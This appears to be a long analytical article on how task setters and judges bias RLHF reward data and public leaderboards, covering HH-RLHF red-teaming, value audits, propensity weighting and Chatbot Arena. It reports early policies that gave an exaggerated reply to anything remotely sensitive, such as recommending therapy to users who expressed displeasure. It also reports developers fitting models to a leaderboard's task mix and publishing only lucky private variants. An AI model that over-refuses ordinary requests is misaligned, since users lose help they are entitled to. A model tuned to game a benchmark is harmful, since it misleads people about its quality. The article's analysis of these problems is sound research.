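OpenAI also told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they ranked responses for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones used in those evaluations. For a request such as a soup recipe, the same response would normally rank first under either set of priorities, so a developer could reverse them and see little effect on most of the task mix.

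Asking people directly for questions about values only partly solves the problem. PRISM's annotators, from 75 countries, wrote 8,100 prompts for conversations guided by values. Bhatia and colleagues drew their test questions from this collection but had to filter it because many of the prompts were purely factual.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks

Anthropic ensured that conflicts over harm would arise by assigning some workers to provoke them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of the work. In both, a worker chatted freely with a model and, at each turn, chose one of two responses to continue the conversation. Workers on the helpfulness version asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness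 version tried to make the model misbehave (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. Training then treated the less harmful response as the better one.

With each choice, the worker therefore judged one turn and also shaped the context for the next task. Helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations got worse. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

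The data shifted toward helpfulness as the project went on. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons, which reduced the red-teaming share of the total from 49 percent to 27 percent.

When Anthropic reviewed the workers who supplied these tasks, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80 percent of the data. It chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, conjecturing that people who wrote well would also judge well. A later check found that workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons. This doesn't support the conjecture, but it doesn't refute it either, since the researchers may have been the worse judges.

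The workers' comfort also influenced the topics. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that Anthropic encouraged red-teamers to pick topics within their own tolerance for risk and did not assign them sensitive ones. Bai and colleagues add that they often invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task. This was considerate, but subjects most people would rather avoid may be scarce in the data, even if they are important.

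In the last stage, the policy practised on 137,000 prompts from the collected data and 369,000 that a language model wrote after reading about ten good human prompts at a time. Nearly three quarters of the practice prompts were therefore imitations of the workers' prompts.

### An audit of the values in the data

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what these conversations covered by sorting Anthropic's HH-RLHF data into categories of human value. They searched nine journals, most of them in philosophy, for the phrase "human value" and narrowed 2,361 articles to 120 that seemed relevant to AI. From these they built a taxonomy with seven categories. Five researchers first coded 200 shared items as a trial, and their agreement reached 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then coded 6,501 items from the dataset by hand.

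| Category | Items | Share (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information seeking, for immediate use | 2,403 | 37.0 |
| Wisdom and knowledge, for understanding | 1,999 | 30.7 |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5 |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1 |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1 |

The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over all of HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4. The WebGPT comparisons contain answers to factual questions, and Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions with answers by GPT-4. Justice and rights had the smallest share of each dataset, with 1.76 percent of HH-RLHF, 0.17 percent of Alpaca GPT-4 and 0.04 percent of WebGPT. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 78 percent of WebGPT.

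The ranking is plausible, but the exact shares are less reliable. The taxonomy is mainly Western, as Obi and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier was trained only on HH-RLHF labels, read at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) of each item and did poorly on empathy and well-being. When people checked 500 of its results, 84 percent were correct. At that error rate, a share of 0.04 percent indicates little more than that the value was almost absent.

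A deeper problem is that the audit mostly measures what conversations are about. The classifier put 1.76 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses under justice and rights, and the other reported shares were also almost the same for both. This is unsurprising, because the two versions of an item differ only in the last response, which the classifier may never have reached in a long conversation. In one item hand-coded under civility and tolerance, for example, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred response goes along with the request.

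*Value Imprint* is thus good evidence that task setters seldom raise questions of justice, but it cannot show whether judges favoured justice when a setter did raise them.

### What judges reward on the tasks they see

Movva and colleagues come closer to the verdicts, because their method starts from the difference between two responses. They turned each response in seven datasets into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes data with a few recurring features, then reduced each difference to about four features out of 32. A language model described the features in words, and a regression estimated how each was related to winning, with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the results were:

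| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---:|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Withholds personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

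These are correlations, and the features captured about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict. Even so, judges on different projects rewarded opposite behaviour. Anthropic's workers favoured refusing a dangerous request, while visitors to Chatbot Arena voted heavily against refusals, often in favour of unsafe content. Those visitors had also written the requests, so people looking for such content may account for both the prompts and the votes.

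Changing a few of these verdicts had a large effect. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that showed the refusal feature most strongly, swapped the winner and the loser, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety tests rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would score 25. Its other abilities stayed about the same. The tasks did not change, so judges clearly have great power over the direction of a value. But that power was concentrated in a small part of the task mix, and if visitors had never made such requests, there would have been no verdicts to swap.

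The sustainability result shows how the tasks can distort even sincere judgments. About 75 percent of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental concerns probably doesn't explain the result. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions people had asked. A traveller who wants a cheap hotel may reasonably reject a lecture on eco-tourism. A reward model trained only on such cases may learn to mark down sustainability in general, including in answers about energy policy. The study did not test this.

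### Whether a value carries over to other tasks

A lopsided mix of tasks would matter much less if a value learned on a few tasks carried over reliably to all the others, because a few hundred moral questions might then be enough to teach it. Without any carryover, the people who set tasks would have to cover every kind of situation in which the value mattered.

Bai and colleagues found evidence of poor transfer between Anthropic's two sets of tasks. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A score below chance means the model had learned something actively wrong for the other tasks. A likely reason is that engaging with the request usually wins in the helpfulness set, while declining it usually wins in the harmlessness set. Policies trained only for helpfulness were also far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour.

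Training on both sets largely solved this problem, and larger reward models depended much less on the exact proportions. This seriously limits the argument about setters, since it suggests that a capable model needs some tasks of each kind but can tolerate an uneven mix.

Agents can also apply a value too broadly. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that these policies had learned harmlessness too well and helpfulness not well enough. A flat refusal scores highly on red-teaming prompts and is easier to learn than being helpful, which takes skill.

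Bai and colleagues partly corrected this by giving the policy a larger share of helpfulness prompts to practise on. This changed the practice tasks but not the judges' votes, so it comes close to showing directly that the task mix affects the balance between two values. They do not report how large the effect was.

More helpfulness prompts could not teach the policy a better way to refuse. The team wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, an approach they called "hostage negotiation". But red-teamers had always chosen the worse response, so after the first turn the data seldom showed a good reply. The team planned to have workers choose the best response instead. In early trials, people had found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while rewarding harmless behaviour, and had made mistakes. Having one person pose the task and another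 judge the responses would also avoid that confusion.

Bhatia and colleagues raise a different challenge, because they trace most of a model's stances to an earlier stage of training, in which it imitates example answers. They trained the same small Llama model separately on WildChat and on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

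Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a view on immigration. But both contain some material on the test topics. Among the related items the team sampled, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. The models may have copied these, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between direct teaching and broad transfer from everyday tasks to political ones. Bhatia and colleagues also mention a 2026 post by Engels, Conmy and others that reports a similar role for imitation in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

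If an agent gets most of its values by imitating example answers, the people who choose the tasks for those examples have the most influence on its values. For InstructGPT, these were mainly the labellers. Only about 38 of the demonstration prompts, or 0.3 percent, were requests for a moral judgement.

All of these experiments tested models in conversation, so they don't show whether an assistant that learned to refuse a harmful request in a chat would also refuse to carry it out as an agent with access to email or a company's files.

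### What raters are for

Whether a skewed task mix is a fault depends partly on why developers consult raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under "extension", raters apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. Under "evidence", they tell the developers something new about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under "authority", a representative group settles a question because of whom it represents, even if the question has no correct answer.

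How a company should choose and check raters depends on their role. If it wants them to extend its own judgement, it can reasonably drop people who disagree with it. If it wants facts, it needs people with relevant knowledge, and agreement among them suggests the answer is right. If it wants to know what a community thinks, or to let the community decide, it needs to keep the dissenters because their views are part of the result.

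Coyne treats InstructGPT as a case of extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's early project fits the evidence role better because workers interpreted helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves. Coyne would use different roles for different questions. A company may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, while questions about drug doses need evidence about facts and questions about offensive language need evidence about community standards. For political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won a disputed election, Coyne favours authority.

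This account is mainly about verdicts, but the same question applies to the choice of tasks. Designers who want an extension of their own judgement should set the mix themselves. Those who want evidence about harm have a reason to let many kinds of people set tasks, because Coyne notes that outsiders often fail to anticipate how a decision will hurt somebody. Authority is the most demanding aim, because a representative panel that votes only on questions chosen by a company resembles a parliament that doesn't control its own agenda. Anthropic's red-teamers controlled much of their own agenda, but some 20 prolific contractors could not claim to represent the public.

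Coyne recommends collecting judgements on different qualities in different ways, and acknowledges that somebody must then decide how much each quality counts. A single reward always contains such a weighting, even if nobody chose it deliberately. In Anthropic's project, the share of helpfulness prompts partly set that weighting. Workers supplied the judgements, but the developers adjusted the balance between caution and helpfulness when they changed the mix of prompts used to train the policy.

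## Why scores on self-chosen tasks mislead

People can honestly judge every task they choose and still produce a misleading average, because the average covers only those tasks. Judges look more reliable than they are if setters tend to avoid tasks that judges get wrong, and less reliable if setters seek those tasks out. Collecting more tasks in the same way does not reduce this selection effect.

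### How the choice of tasks enters the average

Let *q*(*x*) again be the share of task *x* in actual use, and let *p*(*x*) now be its share among the tasks that setters choose. The judges' error *e*(*x*) is the score they give minus the score the response deserves. The ratio *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) shows how over-represented a task is, so a task that setters choose twice as often as it occurs in use has a *w* of 2. The average error on the setters' tasks is

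$$\mathbb{E}_p[e] = \sum_x p(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,w(x)\,e(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[w\,e]$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the average of *w* over actual use is 1, because multiplying each ratio by *q*(*x*) gives back the setters' shares, which add up to 1. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_p[e] = \mathbb{E}_q[e] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(w, e)$$

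This holds as long as every task setters choose also occurs in use, however rarely. An uneven mix of tasks does no harm by itself. If setters ask about cookery ten times as often as it comes up in use, but judges are as accurate on cookery as on everything else, the covariance is zero.

For an invented example, suppose that judges overrate responses by 0.02 when they can check the answer, as with arithmetic, and by 0.30 when they can't, as with a summary of a long report they haven't read. Half of the tasks in actual use are checkable. The error that a developer sees depends on what setters choose:

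| Setters' tasks (checkable / uncheckable) | Average error seen | Average error in use | Covariance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% / 10% | 0.048 | 0.16 | −0.112 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.272 | 0.16 | +0.112 |

In the first row, setters prefer tasks they can check, so the judges seem more than three times as accurate as they are in use. In the last row, setters try to find failures by choosing tasks on which a bad answer can pass as a good one. The covariance changes sign, so the judges seem less accurate than they are in use.

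The same formula applies to the agent's score if *R*(*x*) replaces *e*(*x*). The hypothetical assistant that never practised tax forms scored 0.9 on its training tasks and 0.82 in use, so the covariance was 0.08.

The problem can be worse when the people who set the tasks also expect to judge the answers, because they have a reason to choose tasks they can check. Bringing in a different judge afterward would not change which tasks they chose.

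### People who rate the songs they chose

The closest well-studied case is recommender systems, where a person who picks a film and then rates it is both setter and judge. *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (Vernade and Cappé, 2015) found that the films people rated most often on MovieLens and Netflix also had higher average ratings. Its estimates for random groups of 100 users imply that a film with twice as many ratings as another would typically score 0.1 to 0.2 stars higher.

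Good films may attract more viewers, which could explain this pattern even if people don't mostly rate what they like. To find out whether they do, someone has to ask them to rate things they didn't choose.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, report such an experiment with listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In 2006 they asked each participant to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. They compared these ratings with the ones the same people had given to songs from that set during normal use of the service. The main analysis covered 5,400 listeners who had already rated at least ten songs.

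Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases a listener had rated the same song both times, and the two ratings agreed well, so the listeners had not simply become harsher. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from which songs they rated.

About 94 percent of the participants said they very often rate a song they love, compared with 78 percent for a song they hate and 37 percent for one they feel neutral about. Strong feelings of either kind evidently lead people to rate a song, but the service also used ratings to decide what to play next, so listeners heard more of what they liked.

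Statisticians classify such gaps in data by their cause. Ratings are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with any rating, as when a server loses one record in twenty. They are, confusingly, called missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on ratings that the service did record, as when a listener leaves after giving five low ratings. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing rating itself, as when a listener doesn't bother to rate a song they would have given two stars.

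An analyst can often ignore why ratings are missing in the first two cases, but not when they are missing not at random. Marlin and colleagues note that a difference between the two sets of ratings does not strictly prove that ratings are missing not at random, since a more detailed model of the listeners might explain it. But the difference is strong evidence when combined with what the listeners said about their habits.

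### Weighting ratings by their chance of appearing

An analyst who knows how likely each rating was to appear can correct the average. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) takes this correction from medical statistics, where researchers face a similar problem when doctors choose which patients receive a drug.

Their goal was to measure how well a program predicts people's ratings. Let δ be the program's error on one pair of a person and a film, and let *N* be the number of all such pairs. The usual method averages the errors over the *n* pairs for which a rating exists:

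$$\hat{R}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{observed}} \delta_{u,i}$$

This treats the ratings that people chose to give as if they represented all the others. The correction, inverse propensity scoring, uses the propensity *P*, which is the probability that person *u* rates film *i*:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

If a rating has a one in ten chance of appearing, the formula counts it ten times when it appears, to make up for the nine times in ten when it is absent. Over many repetitions of the data collection, the rating counts once on average, as it would if every rating were visible.

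The same idea corrects the invented example. Of 100 tasks that setters choose, 90 are checkable and 10 are not. To match actual use, each group must count as 50 tasks, so each checkable task counts 0.56 times and each uncheckable one 5 times. The weighted average error is (50 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.30)/100 = 0.16, the correct figure.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where they knew every true rating. They started with 100,000 MovieLens ratings, used a standard prediction technique to fill in the rest, and adjusted the results to match a realistic spread of stars. They then hid 95 percent of the ratings. Ratings of four and five stars were the most likely to stay visible. Each star below four cut that chance to a quarter, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to stay visible as a four-star rating.

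Two of the prediction programs they tested were correct except for one kind of mistake. One predicted five stars for some films that deserved one. The other made the same number of mistakes but predicted five stars for films that deserved four, which is a much smaller error. These were the average errors in stars:

| Program's mistake | True error | Naive estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
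| Predicts 5 stars where the truth is 1 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts 5 stars where the truth is 4 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The naive estimate put the programs in the wrong order, making the worse one look about 16 times as accurate as the better one. It missed the worse program's large mistakes because people in the simulation seldom rated films they disliked. The naive estimates were consistently wrong, with a standard deviation of only 0.001 across 50 repetitions. Similarly, an agent that fails badly on tasks people avoid can outscore an agent with small flaws on tasks people like to set.

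Weighting also helped with real data. Schnabel and colleagues trained one program on Yahoo listeners' self-selected ratings in the usual way and another with weights, then tested both on the randomly assigned songs. The average squared error was 1.891 without weights and 0.989 with them. They also built an online coat shop, where 290 people rated coats they had looked at and coats picked at random. Weighting reduced the error less there, from 1.202 to 1.093.

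### Where weighting fails

Weighting cannot make up for tasks that nobody would ever set, because those tasks produce no ratings to weight. The method therefore requires every rating's propensity, meaning its probability of appearing in the data, to be above zero.

If setters rarely choose a kind of task, the correction works on average but is unreliable in any one dataset. Suppose that 1 percent of setters' tasks are uncheckable, compared with half of the tasks in actual use. In a dataset of 1,000 tasks, ten uncheckable ones then represent 500, so each counts 50 times. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted average is about as precise as an average from 40 tasks drawn directly from actual use. One odd verdict among those ten could noticeably change the result.

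Analysts often limit this by clipping, which means raising any propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) explains that clipping makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the original bias.

The propensities are also usually unknown when people choose for themselves. For the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues estimated them by comparing how common each star rating was among self-selected songs and in a small part of the random sample. In their simulations, weighting with even rough estimates never did worse than the naive average. But the Yahoo method assumes that whether a person rates a song depends only on the rating they would give it. Huang and colleagues found that corrections based on only the rating or only the item worked well when that factor dominated people's choices, and poorly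 when the other mattered too. Correcting for both requires much more data. Weighting for the task mix also doesn't remove confounding, where one trait of the rater influences both the task and the verdict.

Scores can also mislead because the people judging an AI system may be mistaken, and weighting their verdicts does not correct the mistakes. A music service does not have this problem, because the listener's rating is itself what the program tries to predict.

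Weighting scores to match actual use can even make the average less accurate. Suppose the agent in the invented example deserves 0.60 on every task, but judges give it 0.62 on checkable tasks and 0.90 on uncheckable ones. With the setters' 90/10 mix, the average is 0.648, which happens to be close to 0.60. After weighting to match actual use, it rises to 0.76. The weighted average correctly predicts how these judges would score the agent's work in use, but it is further from what that work deserves. A developer who wants to know what the work deserves needs more reliable verdicts on a sample of the uncheckable tasks, as well as the right weights.

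### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the best-known public ranking in which people judge answers to their own requests. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names prevents people from judging a model by its reputation, although it is mainly about how voters' standards have risen over time.

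*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site of that name turns votes into a ranking. The researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model that gives a single score to each AI model instead of to each response. The site favors pairings whose outcome is uncertain, because votes on them are more informative. To correct for this uneven sampling, the researchers divide each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair.

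This is inverse propensity scoring, and it works well for the pairs because the site sets those probabilities itself. But the site doesn't know how likely each request was to arrive, and its weights don't correct for the mix of requests. The ranking therefore reflects which models visitors prefer on the tasks they bring.

A model's win rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks people choose. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, a weaker model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7 percent of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53.3 percent on film recommendations. If 90 percent of prompts asked for film recommendations and the rest for Python games, GPT-4 would win about 58 percent of contests. With the proportions reversed, the same two models would give GPT-4 a win rate of about 92 percent.

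Chiang and colleagues defended the quality of the prompts by showing that they were varied. An automatic analysis sorted them into 600 topics, the largest with only 1 percent of prompts. This variety makes narrowness less of a concern, but the selection effect depends on how the visitors' mix of prompts differs from actual use. They also acknowledged this weakness, since they expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers whose prompts might not resemble professional work.

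The researchers also had graduate students at Berkeley check the visitors' votes. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each contest and looked up facts. They agreed with the visitors 73 to 83 percent of the time and with one another 79 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Each contest matched GPT-4 Turbo against one of two weaker models, and its win rate was 6 to 13 percentage points lower in the visitors' votes than in the students'.

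That comparison measures the error on tasks that visitors chose, $\mathbb{E}_p[e]$. It can't show whether votes would be more or less accurate on requests the site rarely receives.

### The dispute over training on Arena data

A high place on the leaderboard is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to train for its mix of tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much this could help. Several of the paper's researchers are at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

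The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena contests. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, where GPT-4o chose the better answer. They also ran each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
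|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. The paper concludes that the benefits of Arena data are highly specific. The MMLU result supports this only weakly, because practice at open-ended conversation wouldn't necessarily help with a multiple-choice exam. A better test would have used open-ended requests from ordinary users of another product.

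There is stronger evidence that training on past prompts helps with future ones. Cohere received 197,217 single-turn conversations through the site, and about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. The topics were also uneven. In a public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

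Access to the data was also unequal. By the paper's estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

LMArena, which ran the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment did not demonstrate a gain on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has fixed prompts and an AI judge. The objection is correct. *The Leaderboard Illusion* relies on a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and the live rankings, but models trained specifically on Arena prompts might not follow the usual pattern. The experiment makes a gain on the leaderboard likely but does not show how large it would be.

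The two sides also disagreed about private testing. Developers could enter several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 such versions on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4. This creates a selection effect among models instead of tasks, because a version that gets lucky votes is more likely to be published.

The researchers entered two identical copies of a model to show that luck could affect scores. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. Both points are right, because the difference is noise and a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. LMArena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it would disappear as new votes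 arrived.

An eleven-point lead means winning about 51.6 percent of contests, which is a small difference in quality, but it can change a model's place. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, 凤凰网 reported that the top model had 1,527 points. Tenth place had 1,501, eleven more than a model tied for eighteenth with 1,490. The site treats scores within the margin of error as ties, but readers may still see them as differences in quality.

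New votes remove luck, but not the advantage of fitting the visitors' tastes. LMArena argued that private testing helps developers find their best models, which is true if "best" means best on the tasks that visitors bring. Meta's Llama 4 entry tested that assumption. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

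### How the leaderboard has changed

The site, now called Arena, has since adopted some of the suggested reforms. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several private versions. If they later release one, Arena marks that version's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the developers.

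The policy promises a public list of retired models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had counted 205 models that the site had stopped showing to visitors, although the site officially listed only 47. A retired model keeps the votes it earned on an older mix of tasks. In the paper's simulation with four models, the order of the other three changed when the task mix changed halfway through and one model was retired.

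Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a larger change to the task mix. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10 percent of its ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into contests between two models, and since May it has counted the votes from these contests. The new prompts tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve programming. They are probably closer to real work, because these visitors came to use a chatbot rather than to compare two.

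The change also introduced new distortions. Visitors in these contests favoured the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also supplied the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added terms for both effects to its Bradley-Terry model, which was possible because it knows where each answer appeared and who made each model. It can't do the same for the tasks that people decided not to bring, because it has no record of them.

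Separate rankings partly solve this problem. Since November 2025, Arena has published leaderboards for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, so a hospital can give medical prompts more weight than Arena's visitors do. This is a simple form of weighting and has the same limits. For example, only 5.5 percent of prompts qualify for Arena's expert category, so there are fewer votes for comparing models there.

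Arena has moved its video leaderboards further towards self-judged tasks. Members of its Discord community could previously vote on videos made from other people's prompts, and the site published a separate ranking based on prompt authors' votes. Since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote, so readers can no longer use the video rankings to compare authors' votes with outsiders' votes.

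Arena's newer ranking of AI agents also draws on what happens during a task, such as whether the user downloads a file or has to correct the agent. These measures had selection effects too. One score for command-line use counted only sessions where something had gone wrong, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. Another measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, which gave error-prone agents more chances to succeed. In autumn 2026, Arena changed both to count the turns and commands that went right the first time.

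## When one trait of the rater shapes both the task and the verdict

Confounding can cause a reward model to learn a false rule even when every kind of task is present and every verdict is sincere. If people who like long answers also tend to ask technical questions, the model may learn that technical questions call for long answers, although these people would want a long answer to any question. Weighting cannot correct this false rule, though it can correct an average score for a lopsided mix of tasks.

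When a trait of the rater shapes both the task and the verdict, the task predicts the verdict without affecting it. This confounding makes the verdicts on any one kind of task unrepresentative, because different sorts of people judge different kinds of task. With a selection effect, those verdicts can still be representative.

### Experts and novices

In an invented example, half of the raters are experts and half are novices. Whatever the task, experts prefer a detailed answer to a short one 90 percent of the time, and novices do so 20 percent of the time. Each rater writes one prompt and judges the answers to it. Ninety percent of experts' prompts are technical, and 90 percent of novices' prompts are about everyday matters.

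Experts therefore judge 90 percent of the technical tasks, and detail wins on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 of them. If the developer instead assigned judges at random, experts would judge half of each kind:

| Kind of task | Detail preferred, self-judged | Detail preferred, random judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technical | 83% | 55% |
| Everyday | 27% | 55% |

The reward model receives the prompt and the responses, but no information about who wrote the prompt. From the self-judged data it learns that technical tasks need detail and everyday tasks need brevity. An assistant trained to follow this rule suits most people, but not everyone:

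| Who asks | Kind of task | Share of prompts | Answer given | Chance that it suits them |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Expert | Technical | 45% | Detailed | 90% |
| Expert | Everyday | 5% | Short | 10% |
| Novice | Technical | 5% | Detailed | 20% |
| Novice | Everyday | 45% | Short | 80% |

The model serves people badly when they ask the kind of question the other group usually asks. For example, a patient who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together gets a page of pharmacology, while a pharmacist who wants to understand how a kettle descaler works gets only a one-line answer.

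The developer can't discover this from the self-judged verdicts alone. The same percentages would appear if the raters weren't split into experts and novices, and everyone preferred detail 83 percent of the time on technical tasks and 27 percent on everyday ones. In that case the rule would be true. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs more information, such as who the raters are or how they judge tasks they would not have set.

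### When verdicts apply to other people

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this problem with a framework from medical statistics. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so a doctor sees only one of two potential outcomes. In preference learning, the treatment is a task *x* and two responses, *y* and *y′*. The potential outcome *L*(*x*; *y*, *y′*) is the verdict a person would give on the two responses, which is 1 if they prefer the first and 0 if they prefer the second. Everyone has a potential verdict on every combination of task and responses, including those they never see.

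A developer wants to know the average potential verdict across the whole population. The data contain only the average among people who actually judged that combination. Three assumptions together are enough to make the two equal:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y']$$

- Consistency: the recorded verdict is the rater's potential verdict on the task and responses they saw.
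- Unconfoundedness: raters' potential verdicts are unrelated to which tasks and responses they receive.
- Positivity: every combination of task and responses has some chance of coming up.

In the example, raters judge consistently and both kinds of task occur, but unconfoundedness fails. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this assumption is about who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. Raters who write their own prompts can easily violate it. They illustrate this with medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like the jargon.

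If the developer knows the trait, they can compare people who share it. Unconfoundedness then only has to hold within each group, and experts would prefer detail 90 percent of the time on both kinds of task. But this works only if some experts set everyday tasks and some novices set technical ones, a condition statisticians call overlap. The example meets it because 10 percent of the prompts are of these kinds.

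Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts, since people can write endlessly many prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of latent features captures everything about a text that affects the verdict. Some features depend only on the prompt, such as its topic. Others depend on the response or on how it fits the prompt, such as length, accuracy and whether it follows instructions. The data then need to cover combinations of these features instead of every possible text.

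The best response can properly depend on the prompt's features. For example, a summary should usually be more concise than a short story. This makes confounding hard to spot, because "technical tasks need more detail" is the sort of rule a good reward model should be able to learn.

Reward models can also do worse on combinations that are merely rare in their training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took scores for truthfulness and instruction following from UltraFeedback and set each verdict with a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction following the rest. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, in which the correlation between the responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction following ranged from 0 to 0.9. They tested the reward models on cases where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions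 better. Accuracy was 64.5 percent after training with no correlation and 57.8 percent with a correlation of 0.9. On new cases that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent.

When two features are highly correlated, few comparisons show which one matters more. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, if the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the two features favour different responses in half of all comparisons when the correlation is 0, but in only about 14 percent when it is 0.9. The correlation across UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so this is a realistic concern.

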